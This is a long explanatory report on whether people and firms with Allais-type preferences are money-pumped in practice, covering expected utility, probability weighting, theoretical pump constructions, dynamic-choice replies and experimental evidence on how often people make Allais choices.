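# Do People and Firms with Allais-Type Preferences Get Money-Pumped in Practice?

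## Allais choices, expected utility and what counts as being exploited

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics of how people choose among risky options. In this theory, a person assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome, averages these numbers weighted by probability, and chooses the option with the highest average. The French economist Maurice Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, described a pair of choices that many people make but that nobody following this rule could make. Decision theorists have since worked out how a trader could, in principle, offer such a person a series of deals, each welcome at the time, that together guarantee a loss. This report is about whether that happens to real people and firms.

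### Expected utility and the independence axiom

The rule is old. Daniel Bernoulli proposed it in 1738 to explain why people would pay only a modest sum to enter a gamble with an infinite average payout, as Starmer (2000), in *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory*, recounts. If an option q gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on up to xₙ, its value is

V(q) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

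The utility function u can take almost any shape. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, the person is risk averse and will prefer a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. But the probabilities enter the formula unchanged.

Modern economists mostly ignored the rule until John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that it follows from a few conditions on a person's preferences. In Starmer's version, preferences must be complete (the person can rank any two options, ties allowed) and transitive (someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C). They must also be continuous, which means roughly that no outcome is so good or so bad that its probability stops mattering. Finally, they must satisfy the independence axiom, which means that if a person prefers X to Y, they still prefer X's side after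 each is mixed with the same third option at the same odds.

The independence axiom is easy to defend. Suppose you prefer X to Y. If a coin lands tails, you get Z. If it lands heads, you get X or Y, whichever you chose beforehand. It is hard to see why Z should affect your choice, since you will never receive it together with X or Y. Most rival theories nevertheless drop independence and keep the other conditions. From here on, "Allais-type preferences" are complete and transitive preferences that violate independence, typically by giving extra weight to certainty.

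### Allais's two choices

In the usual dollar version, the first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, each paying nothing otherwise. Many people take the sure million in the first case and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. (Allais's own prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs, and 100 million francs was worth a little under $300,000 at the time.)

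The problem with this combination is easiest to see with a hundred numbered lottery tickets, one of which will win. The layout below follows Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022).

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, riskier | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
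| Second choice, riskier | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option you take. If you ignore that column, the two choices are identical. A person who satisfies independence therefore takes the safer option both times, takes the riskier option both times, or is indifferent both times.

The algebra gives the same answer. Preferring the sure million means that

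u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m) + 0.01 u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring the riskier option in the second choice means that

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0)

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides leaves

0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m).

This is the earlier inequality turned round. No utility function satisfies both, so no amount of risk aversion can account for the pair.

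Textbooks usually present the example as an empirical refutation of expected utility. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, argues from the records of a 1952 conference in Paris that Allais was writing about the "rational man", not the "real man", and thought a very prudent person could make these choices with good reason. If Mongin is right, showing that such choices lead to certain loss would count against Allais's position, though not against the claim that people make them.

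Mongin points out that the choices contradict expected utility as a whole. To conclude that they violate independence in particular, one must also assume that people treat an 11% chance of a ten-in-eleven chance of a prize as simply a 10% chance of it. Someone who treats two-stage risks differently from one-stage risks could make Allais's choices without violating independence. Most theorists have kept the assumption, partly because it makes the mathematics easier, but whether it holds matters for any exploitation scheme that delivers risks in stages.

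The other pattern that goes back to Allais is the common ratio effect. Starmer's example offers $3,000 for certain against an 80% chance of $4,000, and then a 25% chance of $3,000 against a 20% chance of $4,000. Many people take the sure $3,000 in the first case and the 20% chance in the second. But the second pair is the first with both chances of winning divided by four. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, preferring the sure $3,000 means that u($3,000) > 0.8 u($4,000). Dividing both sides by four gives 0.25 u($3,000) > 0.2 u($4,000), so expected utility requires the same person to prefer the 25% chance of $3,000. One could also describe the second pair as a 25% chance of facing the first choice, which matters when someone tries to make money from the switch.

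### How probability weighting produces both patterns

The leading explanation is that people do not use stated probabilities as they stand but replace them with decision weights, a practice called probability weighting. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated these weights from 25 graduate students who chose repeatedly between gambles and sure sums. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its average payout, and a 99% chance at $188. So the percentage point next to impossibility was worth $10 and the one next to certainty $12, while the forty points between 50% and 90% added only $55, or less than $1.40 each. For gains, Tversky and Kahneman summarised the pattern with the curve

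w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

The probability weighting curve overstates small chances and understates moderate and large ones. *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998) reports that estimates generally place the switch at about one third.

In the common ratio example, this curve gives an 80% chance a weight of about 0.61, compared with 1 for certainty. A 20% chance gets 0.26, compared with 0.29 for a 25% chance. Under Tversky and Kahneman's fitted value function for money (the sum won, raised to the power 0.88), $4,000 is worth 1.29 times as much as $3,000. That is too little to make up for the lower weight on $4,000 in the first pair, but more than enough in the second.

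The simplest way to apply the weights is to weight each outcome's probability separately, but this can make a person reject a gamble that is plainly better. On the curve above, a 50% chance has a weight of 0.42, so an even chance of $100 or $101 would be valued at less than $85 (taking money at face value), and a person would turn it down for a sure $100. Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979 avoided this for gambles with two prizes and no chance of winning nothing, by treating the smaller prize as a sure gain and weighting only the chance of the difference. For other gambles it weighted each outcome's probability separately, and it assumed that people discard obviously inferior options before weighing the rest. Quiggin's *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982) solved the problem more neatly by applying the weights to the chance of getting at least a given sum, a method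 now called rank-dependent utility. The even chance of $100 or $101 is then valued as a sure $100 plus a 42% weight on one dollar more, and the person takes it. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman adopted this method for all gambles. They applied it separately to gains and losses, measured from a reference point such as current wealth, with losses counting about 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains.

Rank-dependent weights also produce Allais's original pattern. In both of his choices, moving to the riskier option turns a 10% chance of $1 million into a 10% chance of $5 million and lowers the chance of winning anything by one percentage point. In the first choice, that drop is from 100% to 99%, and the curve gives it a weight of 0.088. In the second, it is from 11% to 10%, with a weight of 0.009. Anyone for whom $5 million is worth between about 1.05 and 1.47 times as much as $1 million will therefore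 choose the safer option first and the riskier one second. The fitted power of 0.88 would make $5 million worth about four times as much, and the model would then predict the riskier option in both choices. But that power was estimated from gambles over a few hundred dollars, and there is little reason to trust it for millions.

A rank-dependent chooser never takes a plainly inferior option in a single choice, so Allais-type preferences of this kind could make her certain to lose money only over a sequence of choices.

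### Three grades of harm

People use "exploited" loosely, and much of the disagreement over whether Allais-type preferences cost anything comes from running together three kinds of loss.

The most serious form of exploitation is the *money pump*, a sequence of trades, each accepted willingly, that leaves a person worse off in every possible outcome than if they had refused them all. Gustafsson adds that the victim must know in advance what offers are coming. This restriction is sensible because a swindler who knows something the buyer doesn't can make anybody lose money, whatever their preferences, so the loss is not evidence about those preferences.

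A *dominated choice* is one that is worse than another available option in some outcomes and better in none. Paying $12 for a ticket when the same counter sells an identical one for $10 is an example. A person can make a dominated choice in a single decision, without anyone setting out to exploit them. People often do so because they didn't notice the better option, rather than because they have unusual preferences. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that people sometimes take dominated options when the comparison is hard to see, and that their 1992 theory cannot explain this. A dominated choice in the field is therefore evidence of harm, but only weak evidence that Allais-type preferences caused it.

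An *unfavourable price* is one that loses the buyer money on average. Most of what people call exploitation in insurance and gambling consists of charging such prices, but accepting one proves little on its own, because expected-utility maximisers accept them too. Suppose a homeowner has $250,000 and her utility is the square root of her wealth. She faces a 1% chance of a fire that would leave her with $40,000, so her average loss is $2,100. Without insurance her expected utility is 0.99 × 500 + 0.01 × 200 = 497, the same as if she had $247,009 for certain, so she will pay up to $2,991 for full cover. An insurer that charges $2,900 makes $800 from her on average. She has violated no axiom of expected utility, and she has not been money-pumped, since she is far better off with the policy if the house burns down.

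Some insurance prices are so high that no believable utility function would justify paying them. An expected-utility maximizer who would pay such a price for a small policy at many different levels of wealth would also have to turn down absurdly good gambles at high stakes. Buying at these prices therefore counts against expected utility as a description of the buyer, but it does not show a money pump, because the purchase still pays off in some outcome.

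Each finding below, whether from laboratories, insurance and betting markets, firms or AI systems, fits one of these three grades or shows no harm.

### Cyclic preferences and incoherent probabilities

The best-known money pumps exploit cyclic preferences rather than Allais-type ones. Gustafsson opens with a university dean in 1955 who has three contracts for a job candidate: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the full post to the associate one and the associate post to the assistant one because of the prestige, but he prefers the assistant post to the full one because that difference in pay is large enough to matter. The dean charges him $20 to swap the full post for the assistant one, another $20 to swap that for the associate one, and another $20 to swap that for the full one. The candidate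 ends up with the post he started with and $60 less.

The candidate's preferences are circular, but a person with Allais-type preferences can rank every option from best to worst, so she will refuse to pay at some point in any such round of swaps. The pump that works on the candidate needs no risk, whereas one aimed at her has to use lotteries and settle some of the uncertainty between one choice and the next.

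Some of the best-known laboratory exploitation relies on preference reversals, in which people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Starmer attributes these reversals partly to intransitive preferences and partly to people thinking differently when they choose than when they set prices. Neither is a failure of independence, so taking money from people through preference reversals does not show that anyone can do the same through Allais's choices.

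People can make Allais's choices without having incoherent probabilities. Someone whose probabilities are incoherent might say that rain tomorrow has a 60% chance and that no rain also has a 60% chance. She should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost her $1.20 and pay $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that are each fair by a person's own stated probabilities but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. Someone who makes Allais's choices may weight a 1% chance as if it were 5%, but she will still agree that the chance is 1%.

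### Why it matters whether the pump ever runs

The answer helps economists judge how long departures from expected utility can last in a market. If sellers can money-pump people with Allais-type preferences, those people should either learn or lose their money, and expected utility might be a fair approximation wherever stakes are high and trade is frequent. If money-pumping rarely happens, there is no such pressure, and economists should include the departures in their models.

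Evidence about whether people are exploited in practice matters less to philosophers. Gustafsson's argument that Allais's preferences are irrational requires only that, in some possible situation, a person with those preferences would pay for something she could have kept for free, so it doesn't depend on such a situation ever arising. The evidence can, however, test the further claim that this kind of irrationality costs people money in practice.

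People who forecast the behaviour of AI systems often need to know whether exploitation happens in practice. According to the coherence argument, capable agents will come to act as expected-utility maximisers because any other agent can be exploited. This predicts what will happen to real agents, and a merely possible money pump does not support it. Somebody has to find the agent, offer the right trades in the right order, and take enough from it that the agent, or whoever builds and trains it, has reason to change. Humans with Allais-type preferences have long dealt with insurers, bookmakers and traders who would profit from exploiting them this way.

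## How an Allais preference could be turned into a sure loss

Someone with the common ratio preferences described above prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Suppose she holds a ticket for that 25% chance. A trader who knows her preferences can take money from her in every possible outcome by splitting the gamble into two stages and making her another offer after the first.

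### The pump in numbers

The trader will turn over one of four cards, and her ticket pays $3,000 if the card is the heart. Before he turns it over, he offers to exchange her ticket for a new one for a $20 fee. With the new ticket, if the heart comes up, he spins a wheel that has an 80% chance of stopping on $4,000. Otherwise, she gets nothing. The new ticket therefore gives her a 20% chance of $4,000, which she prefers to a 25% chance of $3,000, so she pays the fee.

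If the heart doesn't come up, which happens three times in four, her ticket is worthless. If it does, she has an 80% chance of winning $4,000. Before spinning the wheel, the trader offers her $3,000 for certain in return for the ticket and another $100. She prefers the certain sum, so she pays again.

| | No heart (75%) | Heart, wheel would pay (20%) | Heart, wheel would not pay (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
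| She refuses every trade | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| She makes the first trade only | −$20 | $3,980 | −$20 |
| She makes both trades | −$20 | $2,880 | $2,880 |
| Loss from making both | $20 | $120 | $120 |

She ends up with what her original ticket would have paid, less the fees, which average $45. Her preferences would allow much larger fees. On Tversky and Kahneman's fitted curves, her original ticket is worth about $737 in cash to her and the new one about $868. Once the heart is drawn, she values the 80% chance at about $2,270, which is $730 less than the certain $3,000.

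However, the trade works only if she treats the card and the wheel together as a single 20% chance. If she thinks of the new ticket as an 80% chance that she may or may not get to use, she will prefer the ticket she has, and the trader gets nothing.

The trader collects only the fees, never the ticket, which pays $750 on average. He also can't repeat the trades with the same ticket. Gustafsson's dean could keep charging for the same three contracts because the candidate always came back to the one he started with. Here the trader has already turned over the card, so the woman has either cash or nothing, and she needs another lottery for another round.

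The trader also takes a risk, because his profit depends on her changing her mind. His first offer raises her average payout from $750 to $800 for only $20. If she pays the $20 and then keeps the new ticket, he loses $30 on average.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

Whether she does so depends on how she handles a foreseeable change of preference. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, illustrates the possibilities with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. A man is considering trying an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and stop, and would rather never start than become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue. A naive chooser starts, meaning to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser foresees this and never starts. A resolute chooser starts and then stops as planned,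 although by then he would rather continue. The economist Robert Strotz described the naive and sophisticated approaches in 1956, and the philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in a 1990 book.

If the ticket holder is naive, she buys the new ticket because she likes the plan of keeping it. When the heart comes up, she drops the plan and loses $20 or $120. She would lose the same amounts if she made no plan and judged each trade as though it were the last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice.

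If she is sophisticated, she works backwards. She knows that after a heart she would pay $100 to get the $3,000, so buying the new ticket would leave her with a 25% chance of $3,000, minus fees. She already has that chance without fees, so she refuses the first trade. She loses nothing, but she also misses the ticket she would have liked best, a 20% chance of $4,000. On the fitted curves, that chance is worth about $130 more to her than what she holds, so she would pay for a version of the ticket that nobody could later buy back from her.

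If she is resolute, she pays the $20, turns down the $3,000 when it is offered, and lets the wheel spin. She may well win nothing, but she has bought a gamble she wanted at a price she was happy with, and she has a one-in-five chance of coming away with $3,980 after the $20.

### Charging someone who looks ahead

Gustafsson designed a different pump for the sophisticated chooser, in which she pays to prevent a trade she would later accept. Suppose she already owns the ticket with the card and the wheel. She knows that if the heart comes up, the trader will offer her $3,000 for it, this time without a fee. Before turning over the card, he offers to withdraw that offer for $20. She knows she would accept the $3,000, so refusing to pay would in effect leave her with a 25% chance of $3,000. She prefers a 20% chance of $4,000, even after paying $20, so she pays. Yet if she had refused both offers,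 she would have kept the same ticket and been $20 better off in every outcome.

A naive chooser in her place keeps the $20, planning to turn down the $3,000, but then accepts it. She has not taken a sure loss, because the wheel would have paid her nothing one time in five. So the trader has to know both which gambles his customer prefers and how far ahead she looks.

| | Swapping out and back | Paying to cancel a later offer |
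|---|---|---|
| Naive | Makes both trades: sure loss | Keeps the $20, then takes the $3,000: no sure loss |
| Sophisticated | Refuses the first trade: no loss | Pays $20: sure loss |
| Resolute | Buys the new ticket and keeps it: no sure loss | Refuses both offers: no loss |

Allais's own pair of choices needs a slightly longer scheme, in which a coin decides which choice she will face. After heads she holds an 11% chance of $1 million, and after tails she holds a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. With Allais's preferences, she will pay after heads to swap to a 10% chance of $5 million, and after tails to swap to a certain $1 million. But before the coin lands, she has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without the swaps, so swapping only costs her the fee. In Gustafsson's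 version, she foresees this and pays a smaller fee at the start to avoid the swaps, which leaves her worse off in every outcome than if she had refused every trade.

In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) extend the argument to people who dislike unknown odds. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds an unknown mix of the two. Many people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the winning colour is red or black. Suppose someone draws a ball from each urn and will tell such a person only whether the colours match. If they match, it makes no difference which urn she bets on. If they differ, red from the unknown urn is the same bet as black from the known urn, and black from the unknown urn is the same bet as red from the known one, so for at least one colour she will like the unknown urn at least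 as much as the known one. Either answer will therefore remove her preference for the known urn for at least one colour. A sophisticated chooser can foresee this and will pay a little to avoid hearing the answer before she bets.

Their last step, from the foreseen change of mind to the payment, doesn't depend on unknown odds. It works on anyone who prefers one option now but knows that, however some question turns out, she will like the other at least as much. The woman with the card and the wheel is in this position, because she will prefer the $3,000 if the heart comes up, and both tickets are worthless if it doesn't.

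### What the victim has to own at the start

In each of these schemes she starts with a lottery. Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, worked out how much the starting lottery matters. He imagined an outsider who knows a person's preferences, can deliver any risk in stages, and can offer her a swap at each stage. She accepts every offer she likes without thinking about later ones.

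If her preferences satisfy independence, the outsider can never lead her to plainly worse odds, meaning a lower chance of reaching some sum and no better chance of reaching any other. If they violate independence in any way, there is some risky starting position from which he can take money from her without risking a loss. To do this, he has to see how her original risk turns out, as the trader sees the card. If he can't see it, he can still leave her with worse odds, but he can't be sure of a profit in each outcome.

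People who start with a sure sum are safer, because the outsider can pump them only if their preferences violate quasiconvexity, the condition that a mixture of two lotteries is never preferred to both of them. Someone who violates it likes some mixture better than either of its parts. The outsider sells her that mixture for the most she will pay, lets chance decide which part she gets, and buys that part back for less.

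Tversky and Kahneman's curves allow a sure loss. Under them, a 10% chance of $1,000 is worth about $148 and a 1% chance of $4,000 about $149. A coin flip between those two tickets is a 5% chance of $1,000 and a 0.5% chance of $4,000, which is worth about $186 because the curves inflate smaller chances more. A person who follows the curves would pay $185 for the coin flip and, once the coin had landed, accept $150 for whichever ticket she got. She would be certain to lose $35. This assumes that she compares the $185 and the tickets as possible gains. If she counts paying $185 as a loss, and so gives it extra weight, she won't buy.

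The trader has little reason to complete this pump. The coin-flip ticket pays $70 on average, so selling it for $185 earns him $115 on average. Buying it back reduces his profit to $35. If he has many customers, his payouts average out, so he would do better not to buy it back.

Green concluded that his results strongly support quasiconvexity but give only qualified support to independence. Someone whose preferences are quasiconvex but violate independence can be exploited only from certain risky starting positions, and he saw no reason to dismiss such preferences unless people are actually in those positions. He also suggested that if people learn their preferences, the exploitable ones should eventually disappear.

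### Whether past risks still count

Theorists who defend Allais-type preferences mostly attack an assumption that these pumps share. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) restates Hammond's result that a person must maximise expected utility if her choices over time meet two conditions. The first, *dynamic consistency*, requires her later choices to match the plan she ranks best at the outset. The second, *consequentialism* in Hammond's sense, requires each choice to depend only on what she can still get.

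Together, these two harmless-sounding conditions rule out the ticket holder's preferences. Consequentialism requires her to choose between $3,000 and the wheel, once the heart is on the table, as if there had never been a card, so she takes the $3,000. Dynamic consistency requires that taking it was her best plan from the start, so she must prefer a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000, but she has the opposite preference. A naive chooser with that preference drops her plan, and a resolute one ignores consequentialism. A sophisticated one carries out every plan she makes, but has to give up the plan she would have liked best.

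Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, kept consistency and rejected consequentialism. Someone whose preferences violate independence evaluates the parts of a gamble together, so requiring her to ignore the parts already settled begs the question. Gul and Lantto quote his view that a risk already borne is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", rather than being irrelevant. When the heart comes up, the ticket holder has borne a 75% chance of getting nothing. If she still counts that risk, she compares the wheel and the $3,000 as she did before the card was drawn, prefers the wheel, and turns the trader away.

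In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose. The coin favours Abigail. If the mother ignored the toss, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again, yet it seems sensible for her to give Abigail the treat. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly, and the mother doesn't need to count risks already run. Gul and Lantto also suspect that the example depends on fairness and reveals less about risk. These replies weaken the analogy with the ticket holder, who is dealing only in money, but they don't show that the ticket holder is wrong to count the risk she has run.

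Border and Segal (1994), in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*, found an awkward consequence of Machina's position. If a person is consistent in his sense and her preferences vary smoothly with the probabilities, then after a sufficiently unlikely event she must choose almost exactly like an expected-utility maximiser. This is because the gambles still open to her make up only a tiny part of the lottery she began with, and smooth preferences are close to linear over such small changes. Most people's present circumstances were very unlikely when they were born, so someone who counted every risk she had ever run should hardly make Allais's choices at all. To keep making them, she has to start counting from some later point.

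Gul and Lantto looked for a compromise. Past risks might matter because people feel disappointed or elated at how they turned out. But if an option that a person would have been happy to choose at the start is still available, and no new ones have appeared, she has no cause for either feeling and should still be happy to choose it. For someone who ranks lotteries continuously and always prefers better odds, this weaker requirement is equivalent to betweenness, which means that if she likes two lotteries equally, she likes any mixture of them just as much.

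Betweenness also lets a person decide what to do in one eventuality without thinking about the others. Suppose that one of your best plans for getting to work is to drive if it rains and cycle if it's sunny, and another is to take the bus if it rains and walk if it's sunny. Then driving in the rain and walking in the sun should be just as good. People who satisfy betweenness can still make Allais's choices. Their preferences are quasiconvex, so by Green's result nobody can pump them if they start with a sure sum. Tversky and Kahneman's curves violate betweenness, since in the coin-flip example a mixture of two tickets worth about $150 each came out at $186.

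Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that theorists should apply the consistency condition only to situations that a person herself foresees and plans for. He argues that the condition is then compatible with consequentialism and with departures from expected utility. A ticket holder who never imagined that the trader would come back with $3,000 breaks no plan by accepting the offer, but she still pays the fees.

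### Can she simply stick to the plan?

McClennen's resolute chooser also turns down the $3,000. Unlike Machina's chooser, who prefers the wheel when the time comes, she would rather have the $3,000 but refuses it because she resolved to.

Gustafsson thinks this cannot rescue her preferences, however one fills in the details. If she prefers, all things considered, to take the money and still refuses it, she acts against her own preference at the moment of choice. If making the plan changes her preferences, she avoids the loss only by giving up the ones she was supposed to be defending, and in his words "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". If making the plan leaves her unable to deviate, she has a way of binding herself that the original problem didn't include, and in some conceivable versions of the problem, binding herself would cost too much to be worthwhile.

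Gustafsson accepts that the outcomes would be different if she cared about keeping to her plans, since taking the $3,000 would then also mean breaking a resolution. But he doubts that it is rational to care about a past plan for its own sake once the reasons for making it have gone, and he compares being moved by a lost opportunity to the sunk-cost fallacy. A milder rule, to keep to a plan unless you prefer to abandon it, would not help her, because she prefers the $3,000.

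*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) rejects this kind of argument. Its answer depends on whether a person's attitude to a risky prospect is one of her ends or only a guide to getting good outcomes. If it is one of her ends, her behavior over a series of choices cannot show that she is irrational. This is a serious reply because the charge is that she does badly by her own standards, and those standards may include features of the gamble as a whole.

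*On The Independence Axiom*, a recent post on the forum LessWrong, argues from Hammond's result that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation, since a resolute person who violates independence also avoids exploitation. The post originally claimed that sophisticated choosers were also immune. The philosopher Elliott Thornley pointed out that they can end up paying for something they could have kept for free, as the woman who pays to cancel the offer does, and the author accepted the correction. *Money pumping*, an older post on the forum, defines a pump as a series of trades that takes you back to where you started. The mistake is easy to make under that definition, because the woman makes only one payment and no circular series of trades.

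*On The Independence Axiom* also tries to answer Gustafsson with the example of an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth in her wealth. Her aim is the same at every step, so she can stick to her plan without acting against her preferences or changing them. But as one commenter objected, people who satisfy independence also stick to their plans. When gains and losses compound, maximising long-run growth means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is a case of expected utility. The example therefore doesn't show that someone with Allais-type preferences can stick to a plan in the same way.

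People can avoid a sure loss without being resolute or even consistent. The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden proved in 2001 that behaviour can satisfy none of the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. For example, someone might follow a crude rule of remembering every offer she has had and refusing any trade that would complete a sure loss, whatever she otherwise prefers. With the heart on the table, she would notice that accepting the trader's offer leaves her with $2,880 when her first ticket would have paid $3,000, and she would say no. Cubitt and Sugden needed conditions beyond invulnerability to derive a stable ranking that satisfies a form of independence.

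Gustafsson might well call that refusal irrational too, since her first ticket is gone. But even if he is right, she keeps her money by refusing.

### What a working pump needs

For the swap out and back to make money from real people, several things have to be true at once.

- **A naive chooser.** A sophisticated customer refuses the first trade, and a resolute one keeps a ticket that costs the trader $30 on average. Selling the cancellation of a later offer works only on people who look ahead and don't trust themselves. Experiments have to settle which of these types real people resemble.
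- **An exploiter who knows her preferences.** He has to know that she will switch, between which gambles, and how much she will pay each time. If he is wrong about the switch back, he has sold her a good gamble too cheaply.
- **Risks that come in stages.** Something must settle part of the uncertainty while the rest is still open, and she must be free to trade in between. She must also judge the stages together when she buys and separately when she sells, and she must already own a suitable lottery, unless her preferences fail quasiconvexity.
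- **Low trading costs.** The trader earns an average of $45 each time, and out of that he has to find the customer, learn her preferences, write two contracts and stand ready to pay $4,000. If a rival offers the same swaps for less, he earns less still.
- **No learning.** Each round needs a fresh lottery and a customer who will make the same mistake again. After a heart, she can see that she has paid $120 to get back the $3,000 her first ticket would have given her. But three times in four the heart doesn't come up and she never hears the second offer, so she may take several rounds to notice.

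## How often people make Allais choices and whether they stand by them

A trader running one of these pumps needs customers who make Allais's choices. Such people are usually a minority, and the size of that minority depends heavily on how the experimenter asks the question.

### How many people make them

Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko's *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* reanalyses 9,152 pairs of choices from 83 experiments in 30 articles (81 experiments in 29 articles in the published version). Every experiment used a version of Allais's original pair, in which the first choice includes a sure prize. The Allais pattern is to take the safer option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. Some people do the opposite, which also violates independence.

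Across all the experiments, 23% of the pairs of choices show the Allais pattern, 15% show the reverse, and 62% are consistent with expected utility. The last figure is weaker support for the theory than it looks, since someone choosing at random would be consistent half the time. With hypothetical prizes, 31% of pairs show the Allais pattern and 10% the reverse. With real prizes, the figures are 16% and 20%. Allais choices significantly outnumbered reverse choices in 38 of the experiments, reverse choices significantly outnumbered Allais choices in 17, and the other 28 showed no significant difference.

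The trader with the card and the wheel could not use his scheme on the reverse choosers, because they would refuse his first swap. He would need a different scheme for them, and he would have to know in advance which kind of customer he had.

Experiments that pay real money also tend to offer much smaller prizes, so comparing them with hypothetical experiments doesn't show whether real payment itself makes Allais choices less common. Blavatskyy and colleagues used a regression to separate the two effects. With other features held fixed, the Allais pattern was about 10 percentage points more common with hypothetical prizes, although this estimate is imprecise after accounting for similarities between experiments in the same article. Making prizes ten times larger added about 11 points when they were real and about 4 when they were hypothetical. The pattern was also more common when the middle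 prize was close to the top one.

How often people make Allais choices also depends on how the experimenter divides up the probabilities. Allais's riskier option moves ten percentage points of probability to the top prize and only one to nothing. The 11% and 10% chances in his second choice therefore look much the same, and people choose the larger prize. If the experimenter splits the points evenly, the second choice might be between a 50% chance of a smaller prize and a 25% chance of a larger one. These chances look different, and reverse choices become more common. In an experiment of this kind that Blavatskyy ran in 2013, 44% of people made reverse choices and only 4% made Allais choices.

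Showing each gamble as a plain list of prizes and probabilities, rather than in stages or as frequencies, also had a strong influence, adding about 13 points. When Conlisk (1989) asked Allais's questions in the usual form, 44% of 236 people showed the Allais pattern. When he laid out the gambles in three steps, only 11% of 212 people did, and 17% showed the reverse. This is a problem for anyone trying to exploit these preferences, because a money pump has to deliver its risks in stages.

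Huck and Müller (2012), whose data are part of the same collection, asked a representative sample of Dutch people and students in a laboratory the same questions. They varied the size of the prizes and whether they actually paid out the prizes.

| Group and top prize (2010 dollars) | People | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch panel, $5.7 million, hypothetical | 401 | 34% | 15% |
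| Dutch panel, $28, hypothetical | 501 | 15% | 6% |
| Dutch panel, $28, real | 524 | 19% | 7% |
| Students, $5.7 million, hypothetical | 70 | 29% | 7% |
| Students, $28, hypothetical | 79 | 5% | 0% |
| Students, $28, real | 74 | 7% | 1% |

Actually paying the small prizes had little effect on how often people made Allais choices, but raising the prizes to millions had a large effect. The general public also made more Allais choices than the students did, so student experiments may understate how common these choices are.

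Allais's prizes were in the millions, too much for an experiment to pay out. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) came closer by running the test with 955 students in Nairobi. The low-stakes version had a sure prize of 100 Kenyan shillings (about 80 cents) and a top prize of 500. The high-stakes version multiplied both by 100, making the top prize about $400, or four to five months of a typical participant's income. Each person playing for real money made only one of Allais's two choices, because asking for both and paying one at random would have made the "sure" prize uncertain.

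At low stakes, 14.8% of people took the safer option in the first choice and 5.1% took it in the second, a gap of 9.8 points. At high stakes, the figures were 56.0% and 31.8%, a gap of 24.1 points. Expected utility predicts no gap. The gap equals the share of people with the Allais pattern minus the share with the reverse pattern, so at least 24% of people would have made Allais's choices at high stakes if they had faced both choices. The pattern is more common at high stakes, where an exploiter could take more money.

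The trader would still have trouble identifying people he could exploit. When another group in Nairobi faced both choices with large hypothetical prizes, 38% showed the Allais pattern, but 45% took the riskier option both times. People with either pattern make the same second choice, but those who consistently prefer the riskier option would buy the trader's new ticket and keep it.

### How much of it is noise

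Not everyone who makes Allais's choices has Allais-type preferences, because people make errors. In the common ratio example, errors alone can produce the usual result. Suppose a woman maximises expected utility and prefers $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but through inattention picks the $3,000 only 80% of the time. In the second pair, both chances of winning are a quarter as large, and so is the difference in expected utility between the options. If her errors are as large as before, she will now more often choose the option she likes less. In the standard logit model of such errors, she picks the 25% chance of $3,000 only 59% of the time. Over many trials, she switches from safer to riskier in 33% of pairs and from riskier to safer in 12%. An experimenter who saw these figures would probably report a common ratio effect, although the woman's preferences satisfy independence.

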